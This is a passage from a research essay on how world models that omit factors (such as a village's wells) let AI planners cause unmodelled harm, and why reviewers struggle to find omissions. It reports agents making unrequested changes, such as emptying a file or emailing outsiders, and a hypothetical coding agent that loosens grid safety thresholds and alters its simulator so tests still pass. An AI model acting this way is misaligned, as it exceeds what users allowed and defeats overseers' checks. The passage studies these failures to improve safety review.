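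The push towards the minimum carries over less directly. In the theorem, the robot drives the proxy to its real limit, which requires finding the exchanges that take from one attribute to increase another. A planner whose model has no wells cannot look for ways to take from them. It damages them only as a by-product of actions that score highly for other reasons, and may leave them far above the minimum. The outcome is closer to the theorem if the model contains the shared resource but not the other people who depend on it. For example, if the farm's model includes groundwater as an input to irrigation, the planner may look for ways to extract all of it.

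A gap in the model can also make the plan itself fail. Suppose the aquifer runs dry at high pumping rates and the model omits this. The farm then gets less water than the model predicted, and somebody is likely to ask why. The farm gets no such warning from an omission that hurts only the village.

The remedies also depend on whether the wells are missing from the objective or from the model. If they are missing only from the objective, a reviewer can look up what the model predicts for them, and a designer can require the planner to leave them as they are. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that a robot that holds every missing attribute constant benefits people whenever it raises the proxy, but they call this hard to require for a large and unknown set of attributes. A designer cannot write the requirement at all for wells that the model lacks. They also propose that a person observe the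 world at regular intervals and change the objective. This can work for an unmodelled factor too, if the person sees the wells and the planner acts slowly enough for people to react.

### Side effects

A side effect is a result of a plan that isn't part of the plan's goal. It is unmodelled if the world model has no variable for it. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) made side effects a standard topic with the example of a robot rewarded only for moving a box across a room. If a vase is in the way, the robot will probably knock it over. A designer who thinks of the vase can add a penalty for breaking it, but may not be able to identify every possible disruption. According to the paper, side effects are also likely to be harmful on average, because the existing state of the surroundings may reflect what people want.

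*AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) tests for this problem with a small puzzle, based on the game Sokoban, in which an agent can cause irreversible side effects. The paper describes listing every safety constraint as laborious and brittle, so it favours giving agents a general tendency to avoid side effects.

If the robot's model includes the vase, only the reward leaves it out. Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar (2020), in *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems*, give more emphasis to the model. They attribute negative side effects to the limited scope of an agent's model and objective, and note that these effects can occur even when the objective matches what the user wants. For instance, self-driving cars in Boston were instructed not to hit obstacles, as everyone wanted, but they stopped for seagulls standing in the street because their models did not include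 the fact that edging forward would startle the birds away. In South Korea, a robot vacuum cleaner caught the hair of a woman sleeping on the floor, a problem that emerged only after the product went into use in Asia.

More recent work concerns language-model agents, which can send emails, edit files and change settings. In *Small Agents Should Know What Their Tools Do*, Kovalenko and Redchych (2026) trace the concern back to reinforcement learning, where researchers penalised agents for making states unreachable. By 2025, the work they review included AgentHarm, which measures how readily agents carry out explicitly harmful tasks, and Progent, which gives each tool call only the permissions it needs. Several studies from 2026 examine what agents do when the request is harmless.

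*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tested 11 language models on 201 office tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. In one task, the user asks to move a meeting, and the unrequested side effect is sending new invitations to people outside the organisation. The models made unauthorised changes in 15.2% of all runs and in 12.8% of the runs that achieved the user's goal. Many of these changes occurred when the request was ambiguous and the model should have asked. Without the ambiguous tasks, the figure for successful runs drops to 4.1%. Success rates did little to distinguish the safer models. DeepSeek V3.2 achieved the goal in 87.6% of runs and GPT-5.4 in 88.1%, but DeepSeek V3.2 made unauthorised changes about three times as often (23.9% against 7.5%). The benchmark counts a change as unauthorised whether or not it would hurt anyone.

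The rates are much higher in tests designed to provoke harm. For *VeriHarm-Bench*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2026) made small changes to coding tasks until an agent completed the task and also caused a particular harm. In one resulting task, the agent has to write a script that appends one file to another and can run repeatedly without adding the same content twice. The agent does this by emptying the second file, which nobody asked it to touch. On the 150 selected tasks, four frontier agents achieved the goal 95.1% of the time, but did so without the designated harm only 37.0% of the time. The researchers chose tasks on which a weaker agent had already caused harm, so these figures don't estimate how often harm occurs in ordinary work.

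Most of the evidence from outside the laboratory comes from complaints. *What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (2026) classifies reported incidents with coding agents and rates nearly 60% of them as causing high or critical damage. People are more likely to report serious incidents, so this percentage is a poor guide to how harmful the typical side effect is. One report describes an eight-hour session in which an agent deleted 3,421 lines of working code and added 555 lines that did not work.

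These studies support only part of the argument about planners. They show that a test of whether an agent achieved its goal can miss what else the agent changed. But the agents' failures are not clear cases of a missing variable, because the agents had information about the things they harmed. The office agents received the full initial state of the email, calendar and ticket systems, and the request named the emptied file. Neither benchmark varied how hard an agent searched for a plan.

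### Longer search in learned world models

In *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, Tian, Wen and Li (November 2026) varied how much planners searched, using released world models that predict the future in the feature space of an image encoder. One planner, the cross-entropy method, starts with 300 random action sequences. The model predicts where each sequence leads, and the planner keeps the 30 that end closest to the goal. It then draws 300 new sequences similar to those 30, and repeats the process for 30 rounds.

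In a task called Wall, an agent has to pass through a door between two rooms. Tian and colleagues ran the planner's current plan in a simulator after every round. The plan succeeded on 56% of the problems after 11 rounds, 39% after 30, and 28% when they extended the search to 60. By the model's own estimate, the plans improved throughout, even as fewer of them succeeded in the simulator.

The researchers call a plan adversarial if the model predicts that it will reach the goal but it doesn't. On the Wall task, the cross-entropy method found a working plan for 122 problems at some point in the search, but its final plan failed on 64 of them, or 52%. Another common planner lost 68% of the problems it had solved. Of the 13 combinations of model, task and planner tested, seven lost between 14% and 68% of their solved problems and the other six lost at most 8%, including two that lost none. Longer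 search was therefore harmful in many settings, but not all.

Among problems that the planner had solved at some point, the model's predicted cost distinguished failing plans from working ones about as well as chance. Restricting the actions to the range found in the training data reduced the losses on Wall from 52% to 37%, but made no difference on a task in which a robot arm moves a cube.

The failures on Wall came from an error of commission, because the model had a variable for the agent's position but predicted it wrongly. In the training images, the agent moved two units for each unit of action, but the recorded positions showed it moving only one. The model learned both rates, so it predicted only half the actual change in position for each action. The planner then found plans that exploited this mistake, using actions that were too large. When Tian and colleagues retrained the model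 on corrected positions, the share of solved problems that the planner lost fell from 52% to 5%.

Exploited errors of this kind affect a search in the same way as errors of omission. A plan can score well because it is good or because the model fails to predict its flaws, and a longer search can find more plans with flaws the model fails to predict. On Wall, 85% of a difference in predicted cost between two plans carried over to their true costs after 10 rounds, but only 44% did after 20.

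A repair that works against adversarial plans need not work when the model leaves out a factor. Tian and colleagues trained a small network to infer the planned actions from the predicted states, and penalised plans whose actions did not match. This raised success on Wall from 39% to 76% without correcting the world model. It works because an adversarial plan tends to be inconsistent with its own prediction. The farm's plan would pass such a check, because a rate of 10 does produce the predicted benefit of 50.

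### Where the argument fails

Leaving out a factor can make a planner's choices worse even if its plans do not affect that factor. Driving faster does not make a road icy, for example, so a car's planner will not create more ice by searching harder. But ice changes what happens at a given speed. A planner without a variable for ice may choose a speed that is safe only on a dry road, and one that searches harder for the fastest route may choose an even higher speed. The omission is harmless only if the factor also has no effect on the plans' outcomes.

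The argument also fails when the missing effect is a benefit. If pumping dried out flooded cellars in the village and did not affect its wells, the farm's plan would turn out better than predicted. The planner may also reject a plan because its main advantage is not in the model, but people then miss out on an improvement rather than suffer unexpected damage. If side effects are harmful on average, as *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* claims, missing benefits are probably the rarer case. That claim rests on an argument about the status quo, which is weaker where the status quo is bad.

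A missing factor can be harmless, or nearly so, when the range of possible plans is narrow. It does no harm if the pump cannot exceed a rate of 4. If the limit is 5, the planner picks 5 and the true result is 34.5, almost the best possible, even though the model leaves out the village. The planner's choice is better than past practice for any limit between 4 and about 5.7.

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) prove a more general result of this kind, Goldilocks' Law, in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*. They consider an agent whose objective contains only limited information about what people want. Under their conditions, simple or random behaviour is safe and full optimisation leads to catastrophe. But for any limit on the information, some objective within that limit, pursued with some restricted strength of optimisation, does better than an agent that knows nothing. The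 theorem does not identify that strength. On the farm, only someone who already knew about the wells would have grounds to choose a limit of 5 over one of 8. The range can also widen later, for example if the farm buys a larger pump, and people may not think to review the model again.

### Would a more capable system have a fuller model?

One reply to the argument is that a planner capable of serious harm would also have a good model. It would have to predict a great deal correctly, or unexpected obstacles would keep stopping it. Dalrymple and colleagues make a similar point in answering the objection that the world is too complex to model. They argue that the most worrying scenarios involve AI systems that reliably carry out complicated plans, and infer that if AI can be that powerful, people can also create sufficiently accurate world models.

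The reply is convincing for factors that could stop a plan from working. If the villagers could shut off the farm's electricity, a capable planner would need to include them in its model to pump reliably. The reply is less convincing for factors that the plan affects but that don't affect the plan. The planner can predict the farm's benefit perfectly without knowing that the wells exist, so it can succeed at farming with a model that omits them. Wang and colleagues' distinction between information that suffices for a task and information that suffices for safety applies here. A system may learn about the wells anyway, since modern AI systems learn many facts that have no bearing on their current task, but its ability to carry out the plan doesn't guarantee that it has.

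Even a system that knows about the wells may not put them in the model that people review. The verifier uses only the reviewed model, so anything else the planner knows has no effect on the verdict. A more capable AI system could write a more complete model, but reviewers would then be relying on the system to include what it knows.

Even a complete model would not be enough if the objective stayed incomplete. Marklund and colleagues assume an agent that knows the true environment and find that it still causes a catastrophe. In their example, a coding agent manages software for an electricity grid and aims to reduce the number of outages and pass tests in a simulator. Most outages are protective shutdowns that occur when a sensor reading crosses a safety threshold. Because the agent understands the grid well, it loosens the thresholds and changes the simulator so that the software still passes,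 which creates a serious risk of a catastrophic blackout.

Their theorem puts a lower bound on the information about people's preferences that a safe objective must contain. The bound is large when safe outcomes are rare and the system cannot be sure of bringing about any particular one. For the coding agent, they suggest that describing one outcome might take terabytes, and that the objective might have to cover millions or billions of outcomes. These estimates depend heavily on the assumption that learning one outcome's value reveals nothing about another's, though they argue that the requirement may be just as large if similar outcomes have the same value. The theorem does not establish how well real AI systems generalise from what people tell them about their preferences, which is an empirical question.

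A fuller model can still help reviewers by showing harm that the objective leaves out. Suppose the farm's model included the wells but its objective did not. The planner would still pick a rate of 10, but the model would predict damage of 108 alongside the benefit of 50, and a reviewer could reject the plan. Greater capability can produce such a model, but it also widens the range of plans the system can make. A system that can redesign the irrigation of a whole valley affects more people than one that sets the speed of a single pump, and its model has to include all of them.

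## Why reading a model does not show what it lacks

To reject the farm's plan to pump at 10, a reviewer would have to think of the village, which does not appear in the model. Part of this difficulty is logical, and even a reviewer with perfect judgement would face it. Experiments on people and AI systems show that real reviewers have further weaknesses.

### What a perfect judge cannot certify

In *Judging Is Not Enumerating*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) study AI systems that write answer keys and test suites for other AI systems. One of their arguments applies to any list that ought to be complete, whether the reviewer is a human or a machine. They imagine a reviewer who can always tell whether a named item belongs on the list, but who cannot ask about every item the list leaves out. The reviewer also lacks a coverage certificate, which is independent information about how many items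 the complete list has, or that the list is complete. Their Observation 2 is that this reviewer can expose any wrong entry with a single question but cannot certify that nothing is missing.

The proof compares two possible situations that look the same to the reviewer. Suppose only five things could matter to the safety of the farm's plan, and the model contains three of them.

| Item | In the model? | Matters in case 1? | Matters in case 2? |
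|---|---|---|---|
| Crops | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Rainfall | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Pump | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| River | No | No | No |
| Village wells | No | No | Yes |

In both cases, the reviewer asks about the first four items and gets the answers yes, yes, yes and no. The model is complete in case 1 and has an error of omission in case 2, but the reviewer can't tell from these answers which case is the real one. Only a question about the wells would distinguish them. A wrong entry is easier to find. If rainfall didn't matter, the reviewer could learn this with one question, and would know to ask it because rainfall is in the model.

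With five candidates, the reviewer can ask the fifth question or learn from a coverage certificate that four of the five items matter. The certificate would mean that one item is missing, and since it isn't the river, it must be the wells. Someone reviewing a model of a real farm can't ask about every candidate or work by elimination, because nobody has a list of everything that pumping could affect. With a certificate, the reviewer would learn only that something was missing. Chen and colleagues note that someone would still have to find the missing item, and that certificates are unavailable precisely when the complete list is unknown.

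Chen and colleagues acknowledge an important limit to the result, which is that a reviewer can notice an omission but cannot certify that there is none. A hydrologist who reads the farm's model may notice at once that it leaves out the neighbours' wells, which proves the model is incomplete. If the hydrologist searches for a week and finds nothing missing, that is some evidence that the model is complete, but its strength depends on how good the search was.

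### Why more rounds of review may not help

Many reviews only challenge what a model contains. Suppose a model needs 12 items and contains 10, of which 8 belong and 2 do not. Its precision, the share of its entries that belong, is 8/10. Its recall, the share of the needed items that it contains, is 8/12. If reviewers find and remove both wrong entries, precision rises to 8/8, but recall is still 8/12. Further rounds leave recall unchanged, because reviewers are checking only the entries in the model and the four missing items are not among them. Eventually the reviewers run out of objections, and it is easy to mistake this for a sign that the model is complete.

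Chen and colleagues saw a similar pattern in a system that produced 43,227 school test questions. Some questions needed a full list of acceptable answers, and each draft list went through an adversarial review. Over successive rounds, wrong entries became rarer while omissions became more common. An automated evaluator counted 316 omissions and 33 wrong entries in the lists. This ratio is rough, because the evaluator repeated only 25% of its "fail" verdicts when it regraded these questions.

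The logic of Observation 2 applies to both answer keys and world models, but omissions affect them differently. If an answer key lacks an acceptable answer, the check is too strict, and a student whose correct answer is marked wrong may complain. A world model that lacks a hazard makes the check too lenient, so the verifier passes a plan it should reject.

Checking results against an incomplete list can also miss the harm caused by its omissions. Chen and colleagues trained a small language model on arithmetic questions, using an AI-written answer key to determine the reward. The key contained about 93% of the correct answers. When graded with a complete key, the model scored 1.9 percentage points lower than one trained with complete keys. On a harder task about synonyms, the AI-written key contained only 51% of the reference answers and the gap was 18.5 points, although that reference was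 also incomplete. Training seemed to go well when measured by the incomplete key, much as the farm's records confirm a benefit of 50.

### What economists mean by unawareness

Economists met a related problem when they studied contracts, because people can't write terms for events they don't foresee. Economists usually represent uncertainty with a set of states, each a full description of how things might be. An event is a set of states, and a person knows an event if it occurs in every state she considers possible. In *Standard State-Space Models Preclude Unawareness*, Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (1998) asked whether this framework can represent someone who is unaware of a possibility.

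In their example, a woman is having a house built and does not foresee that city regulations will forbid the driveway she has planned. She doesn't know that the regulations forbid it, and she also doesn't know that she doesn't know, since the question has never occurred to her. Someone who is merely uncertain about the regulations can look them up. Dekel and colleagues propose three axioms for unawareness:

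- If a person is unaware of an event, she doesn't know that it has occurred, and she doesn't know that she doesn't know.
- She never knows that she is unaware of a particular event, because knowing this would make her aware of it.
- If she is unaware of an event, she is also unaware of the possibility that she is unaware of it.

The usual framework also includes the assumption that a person knows whatever is true in every state. Under this assumption, nobody can be unaware of anything. To see why, suppose the woman is unaware of the regulations, and let U be the event that she is unaware of them.

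1. By the third axiom, she is unaware of U.
2. By the first axiom, she therefore doesn't know that she doesn't know U.
3. By the second axiom, there is no state in which she knows U. The statement "she doesn't know U" is therefore true in every state.
4. She knows whatever is true in every state, so she knows that she doesn't know U. This contradicts step 2.

Their second main result reaches the same conclusion without the assumption used in step 4. It requires only that someone who is aware of a proposition knows some trivial truth about it, such as that the proposition implies itself. The intuition behind both results is that the framework assumes a person fully understands the set of states, but someone who is unaware of a possibility doesn't.

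Economists had hoped to represent unawareness by letting people draw fewer conclusions from what they observe. Dekel and colleagues test this idea on a story about Sherlock Holmes. A dog barks if a man breaks in, and a cat howls if a strange dog gets in. On a quiet night, Watson fails to conclude that nobody came, so he seems unaware of the possibility of a human intruder. But under this approach, he is also aware that he is unaware of exactly that possibility. Dekel and colleagues find it plausible that Watson knows there is something he is unaware of, but unreasonable that he knows what it is.

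These results apply to the standard framework, and other frameworks avoid them. *Interactive Unawareness* (Heifetz, Meier and Schipper, 2004) presents a more general framework in which several people can be unaware of different things. It is also disputed whether the three axioms fit every ordinary meaning of "aware".

Like the standard framework, a world model of the kind described earlier assigns probabilities only to states it already contains. A model may include wide uncertainty about crop yields, but no probabilities over harvests can represent the possibility that the village's wells run dry. Reviewers therefore can't use a model's stated uncertainty to judge how much it omits. They can still believe that something is missing without knowing what, as Watson might.

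### A question that nobody asks

In *The Fusion Power Generator Scenario* (2020), the AI alignment researcher John Wentworth, writing as johnswentworth, describes how a project that looks safe can fail because nobody asks one question. A user asks GPT-N, an imagined future language model, to design a cheap fusion generator. The generator works as promised, and the user publishes the plans without ever thinking to ask whether someone could easily turn the design into a bomb. GPT-N would have answered yes, but by the time other people discover the danger, nobody can withdraw the plans.

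The information here was available all along, but nobody had asked for it. Similarly, a reviewer who asks whether the farm's model contains the village's wells will find out immediately that it doesn't. But somebody has to name an item before anyone can check for it.

The user might have learned of the bomb by asking a broader question, such as whether publishing the plans was a good idea, or an AI system that volunteers warnings might have mentioned it unprompted. Either would help if the system thought of the danger and reported it honestly. But if the system names three risks and the user deals with all of them, the user, like the reviewer of the five-item list, can check each named risk but not whether there is a fourth.

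### Fault trees with missing branches

A fault tree is a chart that starts from a failure and branches into its possible causes. Engineers use them to analyse nuclear reactors and waste stores, and someone has to decide which branches to include. *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) reports experiments, first published in 1978, that tested whether people notice when a chart leaves out major branches.

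The participants were college students, and the chart covered reasons a car might fail to start. The full version had six named branches and a seventh for "all other problems". One group saw this version, and two others saw versions with three of the named branches removed. Everyone estimated what share of starting failures each branch caused.

| Branch | Full chart (93 people) | First shortened chart (29 people) | Second shortened chart (26 people) |
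|---|---|---|---|
| Battery | .264 | .432 | Removed |
| Starting system | .195 | Removed | .357 |
| Fuel system | .193 | .309 | Removed |
| Ignition system | .144 | Removed | .343 |
| Engine | .076 | .116 | Removed |
| Mischief | .051 | Removed | .073 |
| All other problems | .078 | .140 | .227 |
| Correct share for "other" | – | .468 | .611 |

The correct share for "other" is what the first group gave to "other" plus what it gave to the removed branches. For the first shortened chart, this is .078 + .195 + .144 + .051 = .468. Participants gave "other" only .140, so they moved about 16% of the removed branches' share to "other" and spread the rest over the branches they could see. With the second shortened chart, participants moved about 28% to "other".

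Ignorance is an unlikely explanation, since many people have heard of faulty ignitions and starters. People were also told that the named categories probably didn't cover everything, and the chart had a place for whatever was missing. A second study found the same effect. Leaving out causes made the remaining ones look more important, and people who saw a shortened chart also thought a starting failure was less likely overall.

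Slovic and colleagues repeated the test with professional car mechanics averaging about 15 years of experience. The mechanics who saw the first shortened chart assigned .215 to "other", but the correct figure was .441 by their fellow mechanics' estimates. Slovic and colleagues describe the mechanics as almost as insensitive to the missing branches as the students. Yet the mechanics moved about 41% of the missing share to "other", compared with the students' 16%. The groups had only 13 and 16 mechanics, so the size of any advantage is very uncertain.

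Later experiments support the idea that expertise helps somewhat. In *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* (2000), people who knew more about the subject still gave too little to "other", but were more accurate and less biased than people who knew less. People who had to think of many causes of failure gave a smaller share to "other" than those who had to think of only a few. Coming up with many causes was harder, and people with little knowledge took this difficulty as a sign that other causes were rare, while more knowledgeable people relied on the causes they recalled. An inexperienced reviewer who struggles to name a tenth missing factor might likewise conclude that few are left.

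The participants in these experiments estimated shares and were not asked to look for missing causes, so a reviewer who is looking for them and has more time might do better. But the removed branches were familiar, whereas a world model may lack something the reviewer has never encountered, which might be harder to notice.

Professional risk analysts have missed things too, especially causal channels. Slovic and colleagues give the example of the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama, where a single fire damaged all five emergency core cooling systems because their electrical cables ran too close together. An inventory of the plant could have listed all five systems but left out the route by which one fire could reach them. Dams and levees make floods rarer, but they also encourage people to build on the flood plain, which can raise the average yearly damage. In that case, a model that omits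 the new building would wrongly predict that damage falls.

### AI reviewers and planted errors

AI systems will probably do part of the reviewing if other AI systems write more than people can read. Researchers measure how well an AI reviewer works by planting errors in a document and counting how many it finds. These tests use word lists, medical notes and records of computer work, none of which is a world model.

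Chen and colleagues gave three Qwen2.5 language models 240 lists of synonyms from the lexical database WordNet. Each list had an intact version, one with two wrong words added and one with two correct words removed. The models had to state which words to remove and which to add.

| Reviewer | Planted extras caught | Planted omissions caught | Words wrongly removed per intact list | Words wrongly added per intact list |
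|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 70.6% | 10.0% | 2.06 | 1.10 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 86.0% | 14.8% | 1.83 | 1.18 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 86.0% | 37.5% | 1.09 | 5.46 |

The largest model found more omissions than the others, but it also proposed about five times as many additions to lists that needed none. Some of those additions may have been right, because WordNet leaves out some synonyms.

To remove this uncertainty, Chen and colleagues ran a second test on lists with an exact rule, such as "contains a double letter". The reviewer, GPT-5.1, saw all 15 candidate words and could have found any omission by checking them one at a time. It caught 94.3% of the extras and 63.6% of the omissions, but it also proposed removals from 64.0% of the intact lists and additions to 54.4% of them. Its detection rate therefore exceeded its false-alarm rate by about 30 percentage points for extras and 9 for omissions,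 and the second difference is statistically indistinguishable from zero. On the WordNet lists, it proposed additions to intact lists more often than it restored missing words.

False additions matter less in a world model than in an answer key if people can check each suggestion, for instance by testing whether it changes a safety verdict. A reviewer that suggests 20 variables, one of which is the village's wells, would be useful to the farm. But if a reviewer suggests additions to almost every model, its suggestions do not show which models are incomplete.

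Asking the same model repeatedly also has limits. Chen and colleagues had models write each list ten times and pooled the results, but the pooled lists contained at most 55% of the correct items. When each model then filtered its own pool, the filtered lists were no better overall than its first attempt, because the models judged their own borderline suggestions poorly.

### Missing facts in clinical notes

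Doctors increasingly use AI scribes, which draft a medical note from a recorded consultation. A second language model often checks the note against the transcript. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) tested how well such models detect omissions. They checked notes against the transcripts, then made a flawed copy of each. The flawed copy lacked a fact from the consultation in 293 pairs and contained something added or altered in the other 202.

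The experiment used eight versions of the judge, which differed in whether the instructions mentioned completeness, whether the judge gave a score or a yes-or-no verdict, and whether it judged once or eight times. The main measure is how often a judge rated the flawed note below the clean one, with ties counting as half, so guessing would score 0.50. The eight versions scored 0.79 to 0.94 on added or altered content but only 0.50 to 0.63 on omissions. Telling the judge to check for missing information raised its score on omissions by 0.04 to 0.08.

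In practice, a judge has no clean copy to compare a note with. The two versions that flagged omissions most often flagged them in 40% to 42% of the notes with a missing fact, but also in 32% of the perfect notes.

The best version did better when a fact was completely missing (0.69) than when it still appeared elsewhere in the note (0.53). A world model can have a similar partial gap. For example, the farm's model might include groundwater in the cost of pumping but not as the village's water supply. A reviewer who looked for groundwater would find it and might not notice that one of its roles was missing.

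Fox and colleagues ran these judges without reasoning and limited the length of their answers, to match the costs that companies accept in practice. They also repeated two of the versions with a model from Google's Gemini family, which could not run without reasoning. These judges still scored higher on added or altered content (0.95 and 0.96) than on omissions (0.55 and 0.68). However, one of them detected about 20% of the omissions in single notes while flagging at most 4% of the perfect notes, so changing the model made some detection possible.

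Finding what a note leaves out of a transcript is easier than reviewing a world model, because the transcript contains every fact the note could be missing, and the reviewer of a world model has no such record of the world. The judge could have gone through the transcript line by line, and judges did detect omissions better when Fox and colleagues made them check named facts one at a time.

AbsenceBench, an older benchmark from 2025, made the comparison easier still by giving language models an original document and an edited version side by side. Fox and colleagues report that the models scored 86.2% to 99.5% at finding insertions, depending on the type of document, but that their scores fell by an average of 56.9% for omissions. AbsenceBench suggests that the attention mechanism in these models has nothing to attend to where text is missing. Those models are now well out of date, but the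 clinical study found a similar weakness in 2026.

Human reviewers may not find omissions harder to catch than factual errors. Fox and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which physicians reviewed AI-drafted messages to patients that contained planted errors. The physicians missed most errors of both kinds, but they caught omissions about as often as factual errors, at roughly a quarter to a third of each. This may be because physicians have a mental checklist of what such a message should contain. People writing a world model for a new situation may have no such checklist.

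### Unrequested actions in records of computer work

A side effect is often missing from a plan's description but present in a record of what happened. *AgentHorizon* (Lù, Vattikonda and colleagues, 2026) gave AI judges 1,373 pairs of an instruction and a recording of computer work, and asked whether the recording satisfied the instruction. People made the 850 recordings, and the median pair involved 121 steps. To create failures, the researchers paired a recording with the instructions for another, similar task. Some of these pairs counted as side effects because the recording achieved the goal but included an unrequested action that caused cost, risk or extra work.

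Judges that rejected a recording also had to classify the failure. GPT-5.5, the best judge at recognising side effects, rejected and correctly labelled 24.1% of the recordings with side effects, compared with 77.7% of those that missed the main goal. The next best judge labelled 12.1% of the side effects correctly.

These figures are a poor measure of how often the judges noticed that something was wrong. On the harder part of the benchmark, GPT-5.5 rejected 90% of the 301 failed recordings, 107 of which were side effects, and accepted about 30. Even if all 30 were side effects, it still rejected about 77 of the 107, or 72%. It therefore recognised most side effects as failures but often gave the wrong type.

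Some judges overlooked side effects altogether. In one recording, a status update went to a company-wide channel that the instructions had not mentioned. Claude Opus 4.7 accepted the recording as a success, while GPT-5.5 rejected it. In all of these cases, the unrequested action was visible on the screen, so the task was closer to finding an extra item than a missing one. A reviewer who examines a world model before anyone acts on it has no recording of actions to check.

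### When a rule can generate the list

The strongest evidence that better AI could overcome the problem comes from another experiment by Chen and colleagues. They compared how well models could judge whether individual words satisfied a rule with how well they could list all the words that did. They scored both tasks by F1, which combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1. Without reasoning, GPT-5.1 scored 0.93 at judging and 0.67 at listing. With reasoning, it scored 0.98 at both. Reasoning also raised Claude Opus 4.8's listing score from 0.88 to 0.96, slightly below its judging score.

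Models without reasoning could also avoid the problem by writing the rule as a short program and letting a computer apply it to every word. Three small models that scored between 0.26 and 0.48 when they wrote the lists themselves scored at least 0.98 this way. These experiments only tested writing lists, so they don't establish that reasoning also helps a model review one.

Reasoning was less reliable where no short rule defined the right answer. To write tests for computer programs, the models also had to work out from a written description what each program should do. Reasoning reduced the difference between judging and writing from 0.27 to 0.10 for Claude Opus 4.8, but did not help GPT-5.1. Stronger models released since then may do better.

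For some parts of a world model, a rule can generate a complete list of what the model should include. A tool can list every input that a program accepts or every file it has permission to change, and a reviewer can then check whether the model includes each one. This is an advantage of applying guaranteed safety to software first. "Everything that pumping could affect" is also a kind of rule, but no computer can apply it to every candidate, because nobody has a list of the candidates.

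## Methods of searching for missing factors

No complete list of factors exists to check a world model against, so reviewers usually compile a partial list of candidates from a source other than the model, such as a document, a fixed set of prompts, a record of past accidents or the people a plan would affect. They then run a presence check on each candidate, asking whether the model contains it and, if not, whether adding it could change a safety verdict. These checks replace the open question of what is missing, which reviewers answer badly. The search is limited by its source of candidates, because a presence check can't find a factor that isn't on the list.

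### Presence checks on clinical notes

The most direct test of this approach used the same clinical notes on which AI judges had struggled to detect missing facts. Fox and colleagues stopped asking the judge whether anything was missing and built a pipeline instead:

1. A language model lists the medically important facts in the transcript of the consultation, without seeing the note.
2. A second stage removes weak and duplicate facts and grades the rest by severity. About 38 facts remain.
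3. A judge decides for each fact whether the note contains it.
4. The pipeline flags the note if any critical fact is absent.

The pipeline flagged 24.6% of the notes with a missing fact and 2.7% of the complete notes. Fox and colleagues also tested a single prompt that told the judge to list the transcript's facts and then check the note for each one. When the judge could reason at length, this prompt flagged 36.9% of the flawed notes and 6.2% of the complete ones, at about a tenth of the pipeline's cost. It returned only a score, whereas the pipeline identified the missing fact, such as an allergy to an antibiotic. Both presence checks improved greatly on the 8.3% caught by the best original judge with false alarms below 10%, but they still missed most of the omissions.

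On a smaller set of notes, an ordinary judge scored 0.570 at rating a flawed note below its complete copy, where guessing would score 0.50. Giving the judge a list of facts raised the score to 0.634, and requiring a separate verdict on each fact, from a list of the same kind, raised it to 0.786. Having the list therefore accounted for only about a third of the improvement. A reviewer who reads a list of candidate factors and then forms an overall impression of the model will probably lose much of the benefit.

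Averaging the verdicts also hides omissions, because one missing fact among 38 barely changes the average. Complete notes contained 95.3% of the listed facts on average, and flawed notes contained 92.9%. When Fox and colleagues set a threshold on each note's average, they caught 7.6% of the omissions. When they applied the rule about critical facts to the same verdicts, they caught 20.6%, with the same rate of false alarms.

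The pipeline caught none of the 57 omissions in which the note still stated the fact elsewhere. Candidates therefore need to specify roles and causal channels as well as things, for example "groundwater as the village's water supply" rather than just "groundwater". Presence checks also don't replace ordinary review, since adding a false statement to a note doesn't remove any of the facts on the list.

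All of this depended on having a transcript. In consultations that the researchers had written themselves, automatic extraction recovered 646 of 650 facts. Reviewers of a world model have no such document, so they have to find candidate factors in other ways.

### HAZOP and STPA

Safety engineers use hazard analysis to search for circumstances that could lead to harm. In *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) divide the engineering of a critical system, such as an aircraft's flight control, into eight steps. They report that no modern aircraft accident has resulted from a failure of verification. The failures occurred in checking whether the safety requirements covered every hazard, which may in turn reflect a poor hazard analysis or a poor description of the environment. In their view, Guaranteed Safe AI covers only three of the eight steps, which correspond to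 its world model, safety specification and verifier. They want hazard analysis to be an explicit step because it is among the most difficult and failure-prone.

One widely used method is the hazard and operability study, or HAZOP. According to guidance from the UK Ministry of Defence, it began when a company's engineers decided that the quality of their safety reviews depended too much on who was in the team. They asked for a formal technique, which spread through the chemical industry after an accident at Flixborough in England killed 28 people.

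A HAZOP team divides a plant into sections and lists the parameters of each, such as flow, pressure and temperature. The team combines every parameter with a set of guide words, including "none", "more", "less" and "reverse". For each resulting deviation, such as no flow, it discusses the possible causes, the consequences and the existing safeguards. To review a world model, a team could apply the guide words to each variable and then check whether the model contains the causes and consequences that come up.

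HAZOP's prompts come from the plant's description, so there are no prompts for a parameter that the description omits. Elhosary (2024) adds that HAZOP can overlook hazards that no guide word suggests, and that it considers single events rather than combinations.

System-Theoretic Process Analysis, or STPA, takes its candidates from a diagram of who or what controls each part of a system. Nancy Leveson, in *STPA Handbook*, explains that accidents can result from unsafe interactions between components even if none of them has failed. An STPA team works in four steps:

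1. Define the losses to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them.
2. Draw the control structure, with the commands that each controller gives and the feedback it receives.
3. Work out when each command would be unsafe.
4. Find scenarios that could lead to those unsafe commands.

For the third step, the engineer John Thomas (2013) lists four possibilities. A controller may fail to give a command that safety requires, give an unsafe one, give a potentially safe one too early or too late, or stop it too soon or continue it too long. For example, a self-driving car's command to brake hard is unsafe if a lorry is close behind, and a command to brake at the usual moment comes too late on ice. The reviewers can then check whether the world model contains these two candidate factors, following traffic and ice.

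Thomas also notes that accidents often occur when a controller's model of the process is wrong. Reviewers can therefore work out what each controller would need to know to avoid each unsafe command. By contrast, Thomas (2024) points out that a chart that only divides an aircraft's functions into smaller ones doesn't help reviewers find a missing function. STPA has a similar weakness if the team leaves an agent out of the control structure. *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios* (Thomas, 2025) presents a more formal version of the fourth step, which is meant to help reviewers find gaps in their scenarios. This version still starts from the control structure diagram.

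### Premortems, second models and outsiders

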